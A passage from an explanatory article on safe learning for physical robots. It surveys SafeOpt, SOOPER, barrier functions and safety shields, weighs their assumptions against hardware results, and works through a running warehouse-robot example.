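Inside this set, SafeOpt tests the setting whose result is most uncertain, choosing among those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the set. This setting is usually at the edge of the safe set, so the robot in the example would probably go straight to 1.3 m/s. That is efficient if the slope limit is right, but it is about the worst choice available if the limit is wrong. A trial at 1.05 m/s would have shown a margin of 0.4 and revealed the slope of 4.

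Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt tests only safe settings and comes within a chosen tolerance of the best reachable setting after a finite number of trials. The proof also requires a known bound $B$ on the function's *RKHS norm*, a number that grows with how large and how wiggly the function is, as measured by the kernel. The kernel is the part of the Gaussian process that determines how much a result at one setting reveals about another. The formula for $\beta$ includes $B$, so if $B$ is too low, every range is too narrow.

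SafeOpt was first tested on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, then on robots within months. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) used a modified version to tune the flight controller of a real four-rotor drone. Ordinary optimisation of this kind often crashes the machine early on, because it tends to try settings far from the original one, which are the most informative. The drone started with a controller that was safe but flew poorly, and the modified SafeOpt found better settings without a failure.

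In that experiment, "safe" meant that performance stayed above a minimum, on the reasoning that an unstable controller performs terribly. This is a rough measure of safety, since a robot can perform well and still pass too close to someone. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), by the same three researchers, extends the method to several safety limits that the robot learns separately from its performance.

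SafeOpt suits problems with a few adjustable numbers. It treats a whole trial as one measurement and has no model of how one situation leads to the next. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) apply the same ideas to a robot that moves partly randomly and is still learning which places are safe. A place counts as safe only if the robot can also get there and back without passing through an unsafe one. They demonstrated the method on a robot arm that interacts with unknown objects. The theory still requires a safe starting set and a bound on the safety function, and it assumes that the probabilities of the robot's random movements are known.

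### SOOPER: starting from a safe policy

A neural network policy has too many weights to test one setting at a time. Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER algorithm instead starts from a *safe prior policy*, a cautious policy that the robot has before learning begins and can always fall back on. Engineers can train this policy in simulation or on recorded data.

The theory makes four assumptions. Random disturbances follow a bell curve. The dynamics (how the robot and its surroundings respond to each action), the reward and the cost all have known slope limits. The dynamics have an RKHS norm below a known $B$. Finally, the prior policy keeps expected cost within the budget $d$ in every world consistent with the robot's initial knowledge, and from any state it does at least as well on cost as the best permitted policy. This last requirement is demanding because the prior policy will take over in situations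 it would never have reached by itself. For example, a warehouse policy that has only driven slowly would have to take control of a robot moving at full speed.

As it collects data, the robot builds a model of its dynamics with a best guess $\mu_n$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n$ after $n$ episodes. Ideally it would calculate the highest cost that the prior policy could incur under any dynamics consistent with the data, but that is intractable. SOOPER uses the best guess and adds a surcharge wherever the model is unsure:

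$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\right]$$

This is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the prior policy from then on. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the estimate is, with high probability, at least as high as the true expected cost.

At each step $t$, the robot adds this estimate to the cost it has already incurred in the episode, $c_{<t}$. It takes the exploratory action only if

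$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t) < d$$

and otherwise lets the prior policy act. Suppose the budget is 1 and the robot has used 0.4 of it. An action with a discounted estimate of 0.5 brings the total to 0.9, so the robot goes ahead. If it knows the area less well and the surcharge raises the estimate to 0.7, the total is 1.1 and the prior policy takes over. The robot thus never takes an exploratory action unless it could hand over immediately afterwards and still expect to finish within budget.

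The exploring policy trains inside the learned model, where mistakes are harmless. Whenever the switching rule would hand control to the prior policy, the simulated episode ends with a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the prior policy would have collected from there. The exploring policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can collect more reward without one. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, so there is no penalty weight to tune, unlike in the Lagrangian method.

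Training also gives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Besides encouraging exploration, the bonus helps the robot gather the data it needs to enlarge the set of policies it can show to be safe. Wendl and colleagues point out that the best policy may lie outside the current set, and that the data needed to enlarge it may lie in places with little reward. Earlier methods had the robot ignore its task entirely for a while to gather data.

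### The two theorems

Under the four assumptions, and provided that the model's ranges really do contain the true dynamics, Wendl and colleagues first prove that expected cost stays within budget in every episode of learning, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their second theorem concerns how much performance the robot gives up along the way. If $R(N)$ is its total shortfall in reward over $N$ episodes, compared with the best permitted policy, then

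$$R(N) \le \mathcal{O}\left(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N}\right)$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data could still reveal about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ barely grows, a hundred times as many episodes cut the average shortfall per episode to about a tenth. The power of 7/2 makes the result sensitive, though. If $\Gamma$ grows as fast as the seventh root of $N$, the bound no longer shows that the average shortfall shrinks at all. Very smooth dynamics meet this condition, and rough ones may not.

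### Tyres and a model race car

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its motors and the motion-capture system responded with a delay. The penalty for touching a tyre was the car's kinetic energy on contact, so doubling the speed quadrupled the penalty. Leaving the arena also incurred a penalty. The prior policy came from a simulator based on textbook physics.

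Across five random seeds, the car eventually earned about twice the reward of its prior policy, and its average cost stayed within budget throughout learning. The team got a similar result when they repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

In five simulated tasks, SOOPER was the only method compared that stayed within budget every time. The others included a penalty method and SAILR, an earlier algorithm that also uses a backup policy. In another test, a handwritten rule that braked the robot also kept it within budget, but the robot learned more slowly because a braking rule contains no information about how to do the task. SOOPER also stayed within budget when the researchers disturbed its actions with a kind of noise that the theory doesn't cover.

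These results are good evidence that the approach works on a small, fast machine. They are weaker evidence for the theorems, because the algorithm that ran on the car differs from the one in the proofs. It measured uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagreed, and nobody has proved that such disagreement is calibrated. The surcharge is another difference. The proof sets it to

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

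where $d_S$ is the number of quantities that describe the state, $\sigma$ is the size of the random disturbances and $\bar{C}$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the maximum kernel value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, $\beta = 2$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\bar{C} = 1$, $\lambda$ comes to about 5,900. An uncertainty of just 0.001 in a single step would then add 5.9 to the predicted cost, and a robot with a budget of 1 would hardly ever leave its prior policy. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as something to tune. Raising it made the robot keep to its limit more reliably, and lowering it improved performance.

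### Sampled worlds and barriers

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026 by a group that overlaps with SOOPER's, replaces the surcharge with a set of samples. The robot draws $M$ possible versions of its dynamics and accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost stays within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. If there are enough samples, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics, and the reduction in the budget covers the difference between the two.

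The guarantee can require an enormous number of samples. For a failure probability of 1%, four state variables and $B = 2$, the paper's formula gives at least 14,000 samples, and for $B = 4$ it gives at least 360 trillion. (Both figures omit a term that would increase them.) The researchers report that far fewer samples are enough in practice, which is plausible, but the guarantee doesn't apply with fewer samples than the formula requires.

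Their method also replaces the exploration bonus with a requirement that each policy pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. The requirement has no effect if the most rewarding policy already meets it, and learning stops once no safe policy can. This makes it possible to prove that the robot finishes in finite time with a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. On a similar race car, with three seeds and a starting policy trained on real driving data, the method improved the reward and kept costs within the limit. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs during learning.

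Both methods limit expected cost. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) instead aims to limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, which is closer to what most people mean by safe. The robot learns a *barrier function* alongside its policy. This function assigns low values to starting states and high values to unsafe ones, and its expected value falls with each step. If the function is never negative, starts at 0.01 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the robot has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching one. When the robot proposes an action that would break this pattern, the algorithm substitutes a safe one.

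However, the robot has to learn the barrier from its own exploration. The guarantee improves as the robot collects data, so it is weakest at the start, when a robot that learns after sale most needs it. Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on standard control benchmarks and found that it did not reduce the reward.

### Who knows the constants?

All these guarantees depend on conditions containing numbers that somebody has to supply. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every SafeOpt implementation they could find had replaced the proper $\beta$ with a rule of thumb. The quadrotor experiment set $\beta$ to 2, and so did the simulated Mars rover experiment that Turchetta and colleagues used to test safe return.

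It is easy to see why. The original formula contains the term $300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$, where $\gamma_t$ is again a measure of how much the data could reveal. After ten trials with $\delta = 0.01$, and even if $\gamma_t$ is only 1, each range would extend more than 300 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Hardly any untried setting would ever count as safe. Later mathematical work produced much tighter formulas, and Fiedler and colleagues used one of these to compare three versions of SafeOpt on the same artificial function, with 10,000 runs each:

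| How the ranges were set | Runs with at least one unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, $\beta = 2$ | 2,862 |
| Tighter formula, RKHS norm set too low | 1,338 |
| Tighter formula, correct RKHS norm | 0 |

The formula was supposed to limit failures to 1% of the 10,000 runs, or 100. With the wrong norm, more than 1,300 runs failed.

Another experiment used 100 generated functions to measure how often ranges with $\beta = 2$ missed part of the true function. The average was 27%, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so this rule of thumb must have worked almost perfectly for some functions and failed most of the time for others. Success on one robot is therefore poor evidence that the rule will keep another robot safe.

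The seemingly reassuring result in the third row of the table relies on the correct norm, which the researchers knew only because they had built the function themselves. Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody currently knows how to derive a numerical bound on this norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. SOOPER and the sampling method both assume such a bound for the robot's entire dynamics, which is much harder to know than the shape of one performance curve.

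### Four ways round an unknown constant

The simplest reply is to guess high. Brogat-Motte and colleagues note that an overestimate preserves safety and only slows exploration. However, a large enough overestimate can stop exploration altogether. If the warehouse robot's speed settings are 0.1 m/s apart and its engineers cautiously assume a slope of 8, the margin of 0.6 certifies speeds only up to 1.075 m/s. The next setting is 1.1 m/s, so the robot never leaves 1.0. Fiedler and colleagues add that for the RKHS norm, nobody can really say what a cautious guess would be.

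Another option is to learn the constant. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate many random functions that fit the data so far and take a high value among their norms as their estimate. They prove that this estimate exceeds the true norm with high probability, and they used the method to tune a controller on a real inverted pendulum. But the proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. This assumption fails in a case where a guarantee is especially needed, when the real robot behaves more abruptly than the random functions do.

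Fiedler and colleagues prefer to do without the norm. Their algorithm, LoSBO, keeps the Gaussian process for choosing informative trials but ignores it when deciding what is safe. For that it uses only the slope limit $L$ and a maximum measurement error $E$. After measuring $y$ at setting $x$, it accepts $x'$ if

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

This is the warehouse calculation with the error subtracted. If both numbers are right, every trial is certain to be safe, not just likely to be. The paper does not prove that LoSBO explores well, although it did in the paper's experiments.

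The robot still needs a limit on the slope. Estimating that limit from trials would be circular, because the robot would need it to know which trials were safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) says engineers can often get one from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. For the warehouse robot, braking distance is $v^2/2a$, where $v$ is speed and $a$ is deceleration, so its slope with respect to speed is $v/a$. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² and can't go faster than 2 m/s has a slope of at most 2, leaving aside its reaction time. If a heavy load halves its deceleration, the limit becomes 4.

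This reply seems the most convincing, but it covers only quantities that physics describes well. No formula gives how steeply a worker's reaction changes with the robot's speed, and that slope may not exist, since a person who steps out from behind a rack changes the outcome abruptly.

The last option is to accept that the constants are unknown and rely on testing. Wendl and colleagues' hardware results are best understood this way. The theory then explains why the design should work, and the evidence that it works on a physical machine is ten runs of the car, five with each prior policy.

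### Averages, resets and worn brakes

Even if all the constants were correct, SOOPER would limit only expected cost. The SOOPER paper lists high-probability limits on particular states as an open problem. Assigning a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and setting a very small budget would also limit the probability of an unsafe step, but this limit weakens later in an episode because SOOPER's theorem discounts future costs. At 60 steps a second with $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision ten seconds into an episode counts for only 0.24% of its full cost, so a budget of 0.001 guarantees only that the chance of a collision in those ten seconds is below about 42%. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 lowers this bound to about 0.2% but makes the surcharge $\lambda$ ten times larger.

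The probability $\delta$ also has to be chosen carefully for a fleet. With $\delta = 0.01$, the guarantee could fail for an average of ten in 1,000 robots that learn separately. If all 1,000 share one model, there could be a 1% chance that the guarantee fails for all of them at once.

SOOPER and the sampling method also need a reset after each episode, and both teams leave learning without resets for future work. Brogat-Motte and colleagues partly address this by having the robot learn which behaviours are likely to end somewhere it can be reset from, and try only those. A warehouse robot could perhaps treat each return to its charging dock as the end of an episode, but this would not reset the people or the boxes in the aisles.

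The theory also assumes that the dynamics never change, which is a problem for a robot in use for years, though short experiments don't reveal it. SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set, and SOOPER's theory narrows the range of possible dynamics with every episode, so old data count as much as new. If the warehouse robot certified 1.3 m/s with new brakes, it would still treat that speed as safe after they wore down.

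## What does a shield around a learning robot do, and when does it fail?

SafeOpt and SOOPER put the safety limit inside the learning algorithm, so an error in the learner's model can undo the guarantee. A *shield*, also called a safety filter, enforces the limit from outside the algorithm. It checks each action the policy proposes just before the motors receive it, passing safe actions on unchanged and altering or replacing unsafe ones. Engineers can build and test a shield without knowing how the policy works, and the shield can stay the same while the policy changes, which makes it interesting for certification.

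The idea is older than robot learning. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for control systems whose software had to change during use. A complex controller runs the machine while it stays in the region of states from which a simple, thoroughly verified controller could recover it. At the edge of that region, a switch hands control to the simple controller. Bugs in the complex controller don't undermine the safety argument, which depends only on the switch and the simple controller. Aviation uses the same structure, called *run-time assurance*. The standard ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for drones, describes how a monitor and a trusted backup can bound the behaviour of a function that is too complex to certify by ordinary means.

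Recovery RL has a similar structure, but nobody can verify its learned parts in the same way. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) puts a learned critic and recovery policy around a frozen task policy in simulation. Collisions fell from 70% of episodes to none for an arm reaching past an obstacle, but only from 65% to 41% in a large maze. Shields with stronger guarantees use rules and models that engineers write.

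### How much distance must the shield keep?

For the warehouse robot, the simplest such rule concerns distance. The robot has to brake early enough to be standing still before a person walking towards it arrives. Industrial safety standards call this speed and separation monitoring. If the robot drives at speed $v$, takes $t_r$ seconds to react and brakes at $a$, and the person approaches at $v_h$, the gap when the shield acts must be at least

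$$S = v_h\left(t_r + \frac{v}{a}\right) + v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The terms are the distance the person walks before the robot has stopped, the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and its braking distance. (The full formula in the standards adds allowances for measurement error and for a reaching arm.) Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 m/s and reacts in 0.2 s, and the person walks at 1.6 m/s:

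| | New wheels (2 m/s²) | Worn wheels (1.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the robot stops | 0.95 s | 1.20 s |
| Distance the person walks | 1.52 m | 1.92 m |
| Robot's distance before braking | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Braking distance | 0.56 m | 0.75 m |
| Separation needed | 2.38 m | 2.97 m |

A shield set for new wheels therefore brakes 0.59 m too late once the wheels have worn. About two-thirds of that distance comes from the person walking farther while the robot takes longer to stop. If the shield still brakes at 2.38 m, the robot is moving at about 0.5 m/s when it meets the person. With worn wheels, braking at 2.38 m is enough only for robot speeds up to about 1.2 m/s.

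### Four ways to decide what is safe

A distance rule applies to a single moment, while *logic-based shields* handle limits on the order of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) writes these limits in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true always or at the next step. One of its examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The tank's valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened or closed, must stay that way for at least three seconds.

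Their algorithm combines these rules with a coarse model of everything the tank might do. It treats the result as a game in which the water always behaves in the worst way the model allows, and finds every state from which the controller can avoid a violation forever. The shield permits only actions that keep the tank in those states. For the tank, the game had 602 states and the calculation took less than a second. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres before the valve can close again.

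Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield never permits a violation, and that it blocks an action only if the model contains some way for that action to lead to a violation. Both proofs assume that the model covers everything that happens. If the real tank does something outside the model, the guarantee no longer holds, because under the game's rules that case is scored as a win for the controller.

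This method needs a manageable list of states, which is hard to draw up for an arm with seven joints in continuous motion. *Control barrier functions* avoid the list. Engineers choose a function $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary (the reverse of the barrier functions that Majumdar and colleagues' robot learned). At every control step, the shield looks for the command $u$ closest to the policy's proposal that does not let $h$ shrink too fast:

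$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's state and $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. Suppose $h$ is the distance to a shelf and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. The robot may approach at no more than 1 m/s from 2 m away, and no more than 0.1 m/s from 0.2 m away. It slows as it gets closer and never reaches the shelf. A computer can solve this kind of problem in a millisecond or two.

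The barrier condition covers only the next instant, so it works only if the robot can slow down as quickly as the condition requires. A hopping robot can't, because it can't change its velocity until it next touches the ground. In a hardware test from *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a basic barrier filter failed to keep such a robot within its limits, while two versions that predicted further ahead succeeded.

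A *predictive filter* simulates the robot's motion over the next moments and accepts an action only if the robot can still reach a safe state afterward, usually a standstill. This takes much more computation. On the hopping robot, the version that solved the whole problem online ran about 5 times a second, while a learned approximation ran 100 times a second.

A simulated motion is only one of many that could happen. *Reachability analysis* calculates everywhere the robot and the people near it could be, given limits on their speed and on measurement error. If a person walks at up to 1.6 m/s, then half a second after the sensors locate them, they could be anywhere within 0.8 m of that spot. The separation formula is the same calculation along a straight line.

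Reachability analysis also combines well with a stopping plan. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), by Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, the shield checks a short piece of the policy's intended motion followed by a full stop. If the robot could not harmfully hit anyone during either part, it carries out the short piece, and the shield checks the next one. If a check fails, the robot carries out the stop from the last plan that passed. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore always has a checked stop available.

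### Tests on physical robots

Römer and colleagues tested this shield on a Franka arm working within reach of people. The arm had three tasks: sorting red blocks while a person took green ones from the same table, taking blocks from a person's moving hand, and putting a forkful of food into a mouth (a hole in a printed face during the measured runs). In the sorting task, the arm had to be still whenever contact was possible. In the other two, it could touch the person, but only with very little energy: at most 0.265 joules for a hand free to move away, 0.014 for a hand it might clamp, and 0.001 for a fork near an eye.

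Without the shield, the policies broke these limits 56% of the time on average, and at least once in every run. With it, they never broke them, and task success was 80%, compared with 79% without it. A violation means that harmful contact was possible, which is a much stricter measure than counting collisions. The shielded results cover 30 runs for each of four combinations of task and policy, or 120 runs in total. If the runs are independent, the true violation rate with the shield could still be as high as about 2.5% of runs, at 95% confidence.

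The success rate stayed high because the shield only slows the arm along the path the policy chose. In the sorting task, a barrier filter pushed the arm sideways, away from the person, and often into positions absent from the policy's training data. The success rate was 43% with that filter and 80% with braking along the path.

In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (July 2026) used barrier functions to filter the commands of a walking policy on a Unitree H1 humanoid 400 times a second. The researchers had already trained the policy to respect some of the robot's limits, but without a filter it still broke limits on the joints' position, speed or torque 10.04 times a second. The better of two filters cut that rate by 92%, to 0.80 times a second.

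That figure makes the barrier functions look more effective than they were:

| Violations per second on the physical H1 | Policy alone | Filter that stays close to the policy's torques | Filter that stays close to its accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in torque, which the filter caps directly, without a barrier function. Joint speed, which does depend on one, improved by about a quarter with one filter and got worse with the other. Each test lasted only about a minute. The researchers also ran both filters on a Kinova arm, from a starting position the policy had not seen in training. The unfiltered policy drove a joint past its limit and triggered the arm's emergency shutdown, while both filters kept the arm within bounds.

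### Shields for vision-language-action models

A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model may finish its task but knock over a glass with its forearm on the way. The model also typically issues movements in batches, so the robot can be slow to react to something that enters the scene between batches. A shield can check each movement as the robot carries it out.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, describes a shield (a barrier filter) that guards a robot's gripper, wrist and forearm against one moving object. At the start of a task, a vision-language model names the object to avoid and a detector finds it. A tracker follows it through the camera images. In tests on a small physical arm, a person carried the object across the arm's path. The arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the shield and 11 of 16 without it. It completed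 the task in 11 runs with the shield and 13 without it. The shield seems to help, but with so few runs, the true contact rate for shielded runs could be anywhere from about 4% to 46%.

The shield in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. It builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space from depth sensors and calculates a barrier function from the map, so nobody has to name the hazard. In a simulated benchmark, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, but only to 76.7% when the shield ignored the object in the gripper. Overall task success rose from 49.1% to 55.5%, since a collision can also ruin the task. In one group of tasks, success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%, often because the policy kept trying to pick up something that the shield would not let it touch.

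On a physical Franka arm, the shield ran 150 times a second, using two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. In one continuous trial, the arm twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace, and the barrier function stayed positive throughout. The trial convincingly shows that the system runs fast enough, but it is too short to estimate a failure rate.

### Wrong sensing

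A shield can protect only against what its sensors detect. Agarwal measured the cost of this by replacing parts of the simulated sensing with perfect information. These figures are for a hazard that moved 300 mm during the task:

| What the shield knew about the hazard | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|
| No shield | 46.0% |
| Its position at the start only | 30.3% |
| Its position from camera tracking | 22.4% |
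| Its exact shape and position throughout | 18.4% |

Better tracking helps, but almost a fifth of episodes end in a collision even with perfect information. Other simplifications probably explain these collisions. The barrier leaves out the hazard's speed, and the shield only approximates how the arm's links move and does not guard the elbow or upper arm. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model named the wrong object, and the shield protected that object instead.

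Mapping all occupied space avoids the naming problem, but the robot has to touch the thing it picks up, so Wilkinson and colleagues delete the area around the target from the map. If a person reached for the same object, the shield would presumably ignore any part of their hand inside that area. The shield's guarantee also assumes that the sensors never underestimate an obstacle. Even in simulation, with noiseless sensors, some collisions involved obstacles that no sensor had detected or objects that had slipped in the gripper.

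In a warehouse, this problem arises when people are hidden from the robot. If someone could step out from behind a rack 1.5 m ahead, the robot can stop in time only if it is driving at 0.95 m/s or less, even with new wheels. A shield based on reachability can assume that a walking person is behind every blind corner. The robot then has to slow down at each rack end, even when no one is there, so an operator might want to switch this precaution off.

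### Wrong dynamics

The worn wheels make the shield's model of the robot inaccurate, and such errors can be large even in a new machine. Muraccioli and colleagues found that the mass given in the H1's official description was off by more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's weight. They corrected part of the error by hand and added an estimator for forces that the model did not explain. The filter eliminated all violations in simulation, where the model was almost exactly right, but the joint-speed violations remained on the physical robot.

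Under their theory, if the error in predicted acceleration never exceeds a known bound, the robot can cross a limit by at most a margin proportional to that bound, so engineers can set the limit tighter by that margin. For the warehouse robot, this would mean assuming a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² from the day of delivery and keeping 2.97 m of separation even while the wheels are new. The robot could instead measure its deceleration whenever it brakes and update the distance. That would recover some speed, but ordinary gentle stops may not reveal how well it can brake in an emergency.

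### When no safe action is left

Constraints can also conflict, for example when a person approaches from one side and a shelf blocks the other. The barrier problem may then have no solution, so engineers have to decide in advance what the robot does in that case. Agarwal's implementation carries out the policy's original action and records that it did so. This removes the protection in what may be the most dangerous situations. Muraccioli and colleagues tested two fallbacks in simulation on uneven ground, where their filter sometimes had no solution. One made the joints resist all movement, and the other used the policy's own commands with capped torque. Neither kept the robot going significantly longer than the other.

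A shield with a checked stop in reserve handles this case much better, because it does not need to find a new safe action in an emergency. However, it makes the robot stop more often than necessary. The shield's safety also depends on people moving no faster than the assumed speed limit. The robot with new wheels needs 3.71 m of separation from a warehouse worker running at 3 m/s, but a shield designed for 1.6 m/s allows only 2.38 m.

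### Knives, candles and cups of water

All of these shields define safety by distance, energy or joint limits, so they can allow a robot to carry a full cup of water over a laptop as long as it touches nothing. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask a language model, GPT-4o, what could go wrong when the held object is near each object in the scene. They turn the answers into extra barrier functions, such as one that keeps the cup out of the column of space above the laptop. The answers can also require the robot to keep the cup upright or approach more slowly.

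They tested this on a Franka arm under remote control and measured the share of time steps that broke any constraint:

| Object in the gripper | Objects in the scene | No filter | Collision filter only | With the language model's constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | Balloons, paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |
| Lit candle | Balloons, paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Laptop, books | 59% | 42% | 0% |
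| Dry sponge | Books | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column show that the filter enforces the constraints it receives, but not that the language model listed every hazard. Brunke and colleagues checked the model's lists separately against more than 50 constraints. When they asked about one pair of objects at a time, the model found 99% of the constraints, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct. They had also adjusted the prompt until the model did well on their validation data, so it may do worse in an unfamiliar room.

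False alarms matter too, because each one blocks a harmless movement. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) points out that rules based only on the names of two objects can cause them. Carrying water above a laptop is much less risky if there is a shelf in between, but such a rule treats both cases the same.

A semantic shield relies partly on a learned model for safety, which shields were meant to avoid. It is still clearly better than a collision filter that lets a robot hold a candle under a balloon, but its guarantee depends on the list of hazards being complete and correct.

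### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Most stopping plans end with the robot standing still. A wheeled robot or an arm with brakes can stay still with its power off. A walking robot stays upright only while a controller keeps it balanced, so cutting its power makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

The H1 experiments show that a shield can enforce its constraints and still leave this problem unsolved. In a simulated test with aggressive speed commands, the unfiltered policy broke joint or collision limits after a median of 2.6 seconds. The filters eliminated these violations, but every filtered run ended in a fall instead, after a median of about 3 seconds. Muraccioli and colleagues call these falls "physically admissible failures", which is reasonable if the aim is to protect the robot's joints. None of the filters' constraints required the robot to stay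 upright or keep away from people.

Agility Robotics' Digit 5 humanoid, unveiled in September 2026, has a different kind of stop. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot detects people nearby and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close*, writes that it can also move out of the way, and that a promotional video shows it dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Agility's technology chief says the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

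Sitting is a sensible fallback because a robot that is already low has a much shorter distance to fall. But sitting takes time, and the robot has to keep its balance on the way down. If it needed two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 m before it finished. Sitting also requires an active controller that works in an emergency, not just a brake. If the learned policy keeps the robot balanced, the shield depends on the component it is meant to guard against.

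There is little field evidence yet. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, so those hours provide almost no evidence about safety next to people. Claims Journal's article still describes legged humanoids as less predictable than similar wheeled machines and riskier near people.

### Does a shield help the robot learn?

A learner inside a shield can try things that would otherwise be too dangerous, and it may also learn faster. Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded learners in simulation. A car learning to drive round a block never crashed with a shield, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded learners improved faster in most tasks, partly because each time the shield made a correction, they learned from both the action the policy proposed and the action that replaced it. In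 a submarine video game, the shield prevented violations but made no difference to the score.

*Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Elnagdi, 2026) reports similar benefits for teams of robots moving in formation. Predictive shields prevented collisions during training and sped up learning, and the resulting controller transferred to physical robots. But Elnagdi found that a shield with fixed settings often makes robots so cautious that it hinders learning, and proposes a second learning agent to adjust the shield's sensitivity. This reduced the overcaution, but it also lets a learned component influence the shield.

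Shields can also improve human demonstrations. In a small user study by Brunke and colleagues, people steering a robot by remote control broke constraints 5% of the time without a shield and never with one. They worked slightly faster with the shield, completing 132 tasks an hour instead of 120.

The main worry is that the policy comes to depend on the shield. When the shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm can penalize the action the policy originally proposed, which discourages unsafe actions but does not guarantee that the final policy is free of them. Or it can give the original action the reward that the safe replacement earned, in which case training does not discourage unsafe proposals. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. In one of their grid-world tests, only a learner without penalties found the best route, so discouraging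 dependence may make the policy perform worse.

If the warehouse robot came to depend on its shield, it would drive at people at full speed and leave the braking to the shield. This is safe as long as the shield's distance setting is correct. The cautious policy that the robot shipped with would rarely have come close enough to people for that setting to matter, but the new policy would rely on it at every encounter. Once the wheels wore down, the missing 0.59 m would regularly put people at risk.

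Policies trained without a shield have the opposite problem, because they haven't learned how to continue after a correction. In simulation, Agarwal found that the arm avoided the hazard but failed its task in 1.5% of episodes without a shield and in 21.9% with one that guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm. More training with the shield might fix this, since the policy would then train on the states that corrections lead to. Muraccioli and colleagues leave that for future work. They suspect that adding their filter early in training would restrict exploration too much, and that adding it late might have little effect.

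A reasonable compromise is to leave the shield on permanently and train the policy with a limit on the number of interventions, as in a CMDP. Training then favors keeping a distance, and the shield remains for the cases the policy gets wrong. The limit should be above zero, or the robot would never learn how close it can safely drive.

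## How much does training in simulation settle in advance?

Shields and safety critics limit the harm from trials on a physical robot. Developers also try to reduce the number of dangerous trials on the robot by having the policy make its early mistakes in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody. Simulation is also much faster. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) estimate that 3 million training steps on their air-hockey robot would take more than 100 hours. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) ran 5 million simulated steps of the same learning algorithm, on other tasks, in under an hour on one graphics card.

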